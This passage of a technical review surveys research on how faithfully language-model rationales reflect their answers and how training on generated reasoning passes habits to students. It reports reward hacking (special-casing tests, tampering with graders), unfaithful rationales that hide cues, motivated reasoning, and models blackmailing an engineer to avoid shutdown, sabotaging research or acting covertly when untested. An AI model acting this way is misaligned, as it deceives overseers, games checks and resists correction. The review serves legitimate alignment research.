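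These models date from 2024 and 2025. Their low rates don't mean that nearly all of their rationales were faithful, because the test detects only a strong lean towards yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the two names may also lead a model to recall different facts, which could change its answer without making its rationale unfaithful. But they found that the lean was partly present in a model's internal activity before it began to reason, which counts against this explanation.

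### Predicting behavior on altered inputs

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) named this property counterfactual simulatability and defined two measures of it: how many new inputs an explanation lets the reader make predictions about, and how often those predictions are right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a large test. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

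(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the score is 30%. Across 18 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusions held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

Some explanations made predictions of the model's behavior worse. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, although the same principle implied going straight again.

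Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, all released in late 2025. The rate for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was 15.1%.

These percentages can't be compared with those from the other tests. The cue test counts only cases in which a planted cue changed the answer, and measures how often the model leaves that cue out of its rationale. The reversed questions measure how often one particular bias appears at all, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

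### How dependence develops in training

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tracked how rationales related to answers throughout training. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts, with questions such as which of three people is tallest. The target text listed the three heights and then named the tallest person. The researchers measured the share of responses that had the right answer but at least one wrong step.

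The gap was near zero at first, when the model could do neither. It then widened because the model began to give right answers with missing or wrong steps, and it closed late in training. On harder tasks, the gap grew larger and closed later. In the middle phase, the model was clearly not getting its answers from the steps it wrote, although it was learning the steps faster than the answers.

Correct intermediate steps don't guarantee a correct answer either. In one task, the model had to name the only entity that met two conditions. On unfamiliar entities, its intermediate steps were 93% accurate, but its answers were 1% accurate. It could often list the entities that met each condition but almost never found the one on both lists.

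Pengmei and colleagues suggest training for longer so that rationales and answers become consistent. A developer who watches only answer accuracy might stop while many rationales still don't match their answers. It is unclear how far this applies to fine-tuning, because a pretrained model already has considerable language and reasoning skills.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models that read images, each on answer-shown rationales from a larger model in the same family. Averaged over the four students, the share of rationales that described the image accurately rose from 61.5% to 79.3%. The share that supported the student's own answer rose by about nine points.

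To test whether a student's answer depended on the evidence its rationale cited, Lee and colleagues edited each image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the student became less confident. For instance, if a student said that a picture was persuasive because of the coffee machine, the edit might remove the machine. The untrained models did best on this measure, and one of the four students became notably less sensitive to the edits after training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models, which they had asked for varied evidence, listed minor details along with decisive ones, and that the students learned to cite both. Training made the rationales more accurate and more consistent with the answers, but not better at identifying what the answers depended on.

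### What selection favors

Developers choose rationales that reach the right answer, read well or are rated highly by a judge, and these criteria all assess each text on its own. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that standard training objectives also score each output separately. Faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the model's behavior on other inputs, so no score for a single text can measure it fully.

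Selection can favor unfaithful rationales. Suppose a generator picks (b) for the grapes question because the last three exemplars had the answer (b). Any sensible filter will discard a rationale that gives this reason and keep one about what a shopper needs. That is the right choice for training text, but it
removes the faithful rationale. The same happens when a developer discards rationales that mention a hint. Human preference can't prevent this, since the crowd workers who preferred STaR's rationales could judge only how the rationales read.

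Results from reinforcement learning show a similar conflict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, and rarely mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training method made it mention the hints much more often. In the 2025 experiment with six kinds of hint, however, rewarding answers improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

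Keeping only rationales that reach correct answers may also improve faithfulness a little. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label 1,183 rationales from four models as faithful or unfaithful. About 33% were unfaithful overall, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. On one math dataset, though, a model with 88.6% accuracy had 26% unfaithful rationales, while a model with 75.3% accuracy had 22%. The experts could judge only from signs in the text, such as skipped steps, so their labels would miss a rationale that reads well but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

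Making explanations look more human can also make them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers explanations in which the model edits an input to try to reverse its own decision. When the prompt guided the model with rationales, its edits were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to reverse the decision.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied models that judge which of two replies is better and give reasons. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. The human expert preferred the second reply, mainly because the first was too long and left out the app's name. The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second reply. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised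 the reply for its emojis and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

Training a judge only on correct choices reduced its agreement with human reasons. The researchers then multiplied the reward for the right choice by a score for matching the experts' reasons, so a right choice with none of those reasons received no reward. Agreement rose from 25% to 37%. This made the judge's reasons more valid but may not have made them more faithful. o3-mini's poor reasons would be faithful if it really preferred the second reply for its emojis.

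### Training for faithfulness

A developer can also reward faithfulness directly by comparing rationales with measured behavior. Hase and Potts call their method counterfactual simulation training. With cues, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as the professor's opinion, and writes a rationale. It also answers the question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question, rationale and answer, and predicts the answer without the cue. If it is right, the rationale counts as faithful.
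3. The model rewrites each rationale that failed so that it states the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
4. Training raises the probability of the faithful rationales and lowers that of the unfaithful ones. The process runs for up to six rounds.

In step 3, the model writes a rationale for an answer it already has, much as in answer-shown generation, but the new rationale has to agree with what the model did when the researchers removed the cue.

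The simulator should detect a cue's influence where it exists and should not report one where it doesn't. Hase and Potts score this with the geometric mean

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that detects 80% and clears 90% scores about 85%, the geometric mean of the two rates. The training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, on natural language inference. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

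The method makes rationales more likely to mention the professor's influence, but it does not stop the model from following the professor. The gains also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. When Hase and Potts replaced cues with ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points. They also found that larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before this training but gained more from it.

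To cover a wider range of causes, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) had a language model find odd behavior in real conversations and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) because it relied on the names of the two inputs instead of the arithmetic, which doesn't treat them as a maximum and a minimum. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the inputs were renamed a and b.

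Models trained on such experiments became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behavior, even for planted cues they had never seen in training. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. An 8-billion-parameter model did not improve at recognizing the influence of a cue, while a much larger one improved from 59% to 68%. For other behavior, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but they misled strong models because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

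### Self-explanation and explanation by another model

If a model has access to information about its own workings that outsiders can't observe, its rationales could be more faithful than rationales written by a stronger model. Researchers call this the privileged access hypothesis.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained two explainer models, one starting from Qwen3-8B itself and one from Llama-3.1-8B, to say whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Both explainers were trained on the same measurements of Qwen3-8B's answers with and without the hint.

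| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Fully correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

In another task, explainer models described what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on most measures, but the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. An explainer's success seems to depend on how closely its internal activity resembles that of the model it explains, so a close relative may have much the same advantage as the model itself.

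Other results conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that, without any special training, a model's own explanations predicted its behavior better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on naturally occurring cases to predict their own behavior and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models judged their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. Any advantage may therefore depend on the kind of behavior.

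Even where the advantage is real, little of it applies to rationales for training data. Li and colleagues trained their explainers on measured effects, which a few-shot prompt doesn't provide, and without that training the model almost always failed. Their explainers also described what a model does, whereas a training rationale explains why a dataset's label is right.

Rationales that the student's own starting model generates without seeing the answer are the most likely to be faithful, because that model reached those answers itself. Fine-tuning then changes the model, so its old explanations may no longer fit. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can sometimes change along with its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on measured explanations of its earlier behavior, with a KL penalty for drifting from that behavior. The model still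 drifted somewhat, and where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behavior in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Training on explanations from a different model that behaved similarly often had the same effect.

Without the penalty, the trained model described its old behavior better than its new behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning on rationales uses neither the penalty nor the measured explanations, so a developer can't assume that self-generated rationales will stay faithful. None of these experiments compares students trained on their own rationales with students trained on a stronger model's. A developer who needs faithful rationales could make that comparison by fine-tuning a separate copy of the same student on each set and running the cue and inserted-error tests on both copies.

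## Habits and values the student learns from the rationales

A rationale doesn't have to be faithful to change how the student behaves. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every sentence in it, including sentences about what the answer is meant to achieve. Suppose a training example asks an assistant to delete a server's log files, and the right answer is to refuse. These two invented rationales both lead to a refusal:

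| Rationale | What the same reasoning recommends if nobody would notice |
|---|---|
| The server's owner hasn't agreed to this, so the files should stay. | Refuse |
| Someone would notice the gap and trace it to me, so the files should stay. | Delete the files |

Both rationales pass an answer check. The reasoning in the one about getting caught supports refusing, so it isn't a false positive. The difference between the two matters only in new cases, and only if the student generalizes from the reason as well as the answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest students often do.

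### Thinking about a hack without carrying it out

Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. In programming, a common form is special-casing, where the code checks for a particular test input and returns the output needed to pass. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to hack from answers that contain no hacks.

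The instruction-tuned GPT-4o-mini received simple coding problems along with the test cases, one of which was wrong. For instance, one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0.

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code. It did so in 28% of its responses.
2. The researchers drew ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and by hand. The final set had 146 examples.
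3. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini with the system prompt still in place, and another copy without it.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the system prompt in place hacked less than before, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more, even though every solution it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning before the code offers an explanation. In the smallest-number problem, the model wrote that it could build a workaround for the wrong test but would "initially implement the correct logic first", and its code was correct. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. Most of the other traces looked innocent.

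Let s be an instruction that the generator sees and the student doesn't. The rationales that survive filtering are draws from

p(r | x, s, answer acceptable)

and fine-tuning moves the student's p(r | x) towards this distribution. Suppose remarks about working around a test appear in 10% of the kept rationales but in only 1% of those the student would write unprompted. Training pushes the student from 1% towards 10%, and a filter that checks only the code does nothing to prevent this.

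Training on the traces also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after this training, but still more than when the system prompt was kept in the training text. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a student on the code alone, so they can't rule out that the solutions caused part of the effect. The experiment also covers only one type of task, and they think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

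In few-shot generation, the exemplars can serve as s. If their rationales mention satisfying a grader, the new rationales will too, and a student trained without the exemplars may learn to think about graders unprompted. STaR's hints are also visible to the generator but not to the student.

Training data that contains actual hacks is a more obvious danger. Lu Wang (2026) helped build Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can either solve a math puzzle or tamper with the program that grades it. The environment checks the math separately from the grader's verdict, so researchers can measure how often a model cheats. Open models learned to cheat during supervised fine-tuning even when only a small fraction of the training traces contained cheating.

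### Making excuses for a preferred choice

A model engages in motivated reasoning when it leans towards a conclusion and writes arguments to justify it. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested whether students pick up this habit from rationales. One generator was the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B. The other was a variant trained to favor gambles, which sometimes rationalized choosing one against a rule. Told to take a guaranteed $50 over a coin toss for $120, such a model might argue that the rule only protects people who can't afford to lose. (This example is invented.)

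Each generator wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets:

- dilemmas in which either option was allowed
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option
- a mix of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

This gave six training sets, each used to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B. The copies that learned from the ordinary model control for the effect of the dilemmas themselves. Students of the gambling variant became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even with data in which no answer would have broken the rule, so a filter for broken rules would have nothing to remove.

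Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 also picked up the habit, so the student doesn't have to come from the generator's own family. It is unclear exactly what the students learned. They may have copied the style of argument, or they may have acquired a preference for gambles and used an existing ability to argue when a rule prohibited one. In the second case, deleting the excuses from the training text would not be enough to prevent the habit.

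This gives developers a reason to consider a generator's training history as well as its accuracy. The variant's habit came from reinforcement learning, which a plain base model has not had. But base models can also produce after-the-fact reasoning, as Llama 3.1 70B's answers to reversed questions showed. Rationales generated with the answer shown also start from a fixed conclusion. Koghuashvili did not test whether training a student on such rationales, when their conclusions are correct, makes it more likely to rationalize elsewhere.

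### Traits that readers can't find

In the cases so far, a careful reader could have found at least some of the warning signs. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that traits can also pass through text that has nothing to do with them. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those sequences. In the paper's illustration, which Willison reproduces in a post also titled *Subliminal Learning*, the owl-loving model is asked to extend the list 693, 738, 556 and adds 347 and 982. GPT-4.1 names the dolphin as its favorite animal before training on such lists, and the owl afterwards.

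The effect persisted after a filter removed all references to the trait, and it also occurred when the training text was code or reasoning traces. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the generator and student had different base models.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the generator's parameters differ from the student's by a small change d, which gave the generator its trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs with respect to its parameters, so that the two models' outputs differ by about J · d. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by

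Δ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

The part of this change that points towards the generator has the sign of

d · Δ = η · |J · d|² ≥ 0

A small training step therefore never moves the student away from the generator, whatever the training text is about. If the two models started from different parameters, their outputs no longer differ by J · d, so the result is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this.

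If a base model writes rationales for itself, there is no parameter difference to pass on (d is zero). If an instruction-tuned model writes them for its own base version, d includes everything that the later training changed. A prompt can also supply the trait, as in *Subliminal Learning*, where the owl-loving generator was a model prompted to love owls.

Similar problems have appeared outside the laboratory. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the generator, the model that had written the fine-tuning responses. Having a different model write the responses to some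 small sets of prompts removed these two traits, while dropping those prompts did not. Dropping them probably failed because the remaining responses still came from the old generator, whereas new responses also showed the student another way to behave. Negative emotion depended less on the generator.

Students don't always inherit the teacher's traits, though. Yu and colleagues trained students from an American base model on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls, but the students showed no more censorship than their base model. This fits the finding that hidden traits transfer only when teacher and student share a base model. The financial problems may also have given the students nothing to learn about censorship, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

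Using a generator from another model family therefore blocks one way that habits pass to the student, and Yang and colleagues' comparison showed that such a generator need not be a worse teacher. But the student can still pick up habits from what the reasoning openly says. Talk of test cases made GPT-4.1 hack more than it otherwise would have, and excuses for gambling passed from Qwen to Gemma.

### Reasons that improve behavior

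The same mechanism can be useful. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training texts meant to stop this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

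The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts of Claude in similar situations, all ending in the right action, and had only a small effect. Another version was generated with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, which were removed before training. The actions in these responses were still correct, but the responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice instead of ignoring the temptation.

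In the third kind of text, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions and replies. It then rewrote each reply after being shown the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have.

| Training text | Size | Misbehavior |
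|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, right action with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, more text | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

Adding the reasons reduced misbehavior far more than showing the right action did. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar situations, but used only about a twenty-eighth as much text. Almost all of its benefit depended on the final rewrite, but rewriting can change the quality of the advice as well as its reasons, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

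Training on situations close to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but did not improve results on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of these audits. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on situations like those in the test.

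Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking in these datasets, so the reasons appeared in the visible reply, not in a reasoning trace. The student benefited from reasons it didn't have to reproduce as private reasoning, as with the action summaries that Kopiczko and colleagues placed outside the reasoning space.

Other training texts were stories about an AI that acts according to the constitution, which a pretrained model was prompted to write. A story can include a character's reasons for a choice. The researchers trained a base model on the stories first and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers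 don't know whether the stories need to show particular reasoning or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would work.

In these results, as in the work on reward hacking, what the student learned depended on how the text differed from what its training prompt would lead one to expect. Azarbal and colleagues generated honest code under a bad instruction, removed the instruction before training, and got a worse student. Kutasov and colleagues generated responses under a good instruction, removed it before training, and got a better one. They reduced misbehavior further by putting a bad instruction ("You stop at nothing to achieve your goals") before good responses during training.

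### Rationales that cite a written policy

OpenAI had already used reasons drawn from a written policy in 2024, in a method called deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues described it for the company's o-series reasoning models:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
2. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
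3. The student trains on the request, trace and answer, without the policy in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge that sees the policy and the answer but not the trace.

Because the policy (s in the earlier notation) is missing in step 3, the student has to learn to recall it. A trace might explain that the policy allows general information about a poison but not instructions for using it. The refusal alone would not show this distinction, which the student can apply to other substances.

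In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research applied the method to covert behavior, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. The traces cited a short set of principles against deception. Covert actions by the reasoning model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide set of tests. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which reduced covert behavior. The figures therefore probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

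### How far the lessons carry

Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging than *Teaching Claude Why* suggested. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also refers to recent incidents in which Claude directed cyberattacks at real people and systems.

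This is a general judgment in a statement of research priorities, not an experiment that compares training texts, so it doesn't overturn the results in the table above. But it covers newer models and a wider range of situations, and some of the evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* supports it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

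The results suggest that training on reasons generalizes better than training on right actions alone, but not so well that a developer can assume it will carry over to a new setting.

### Checks before training

Readers can also use the hand-checked sample for estimating false positives to see what motives appear in the rationales. For each rationale, they can ask what someone following the same reason would do if the circumstances changed, as in the log files example. Rationales that mention graders, getting caught or exceptions to a rule deserve a closer look even when the answer is right.

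A sample is less likely to catch rare problems. If 1% of the rationales show a bad motive, a sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, but if only 0.1% do, the chance is 33%. Since a small fraction of cheating traces can be enough to teach cheating, it is worth also searching the whole dataset. Azarbal and colleagues searched their traces for words such as "incorrect" and "test", then looked more closely and found two or three hacks that the language model had missed.

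Some motives leave no clear sign in the text. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on models given a hint about the answer. The probes could identify motivated reasoning even where the written rationale gave little indication of it, and some worked before the model had written its first word. Developers can use such probes only if they have access to the generator's internal activity. Written reasoning may also become less informative, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

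Comparing generators can reveal unwanted traits that a developer misses when reading the rationales. The developer can have two generators from different families write rationales for the same few thousand questions, then fine-tune one copy of the student on each set and a third on the answers alone. If only one of the copies trained on rationales develops an unwanted trait, its rationales are the likely cause. Engels and Nanda's findings suggest replacing that generator's text with another model's instead of just deleting the suspicious examples.

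These copies need tests far from the training data. For a student trained on questions like the one about grapes, these might include a coding problem with a faulty test case, a rule that conflicts with an attractive option, and a task in which the model can act without supervision. It is hard to predict which behaviors will change. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project that trained models to show more or less of 24 tendencies and measured the effect of each on the others. Outsiders and project members then tried to predict the effects. The best prediction had a correlation of 0.30 or 0.36 with the results, depending on how the scoring treated blank entries, and the highest achievable score was about 0.85.
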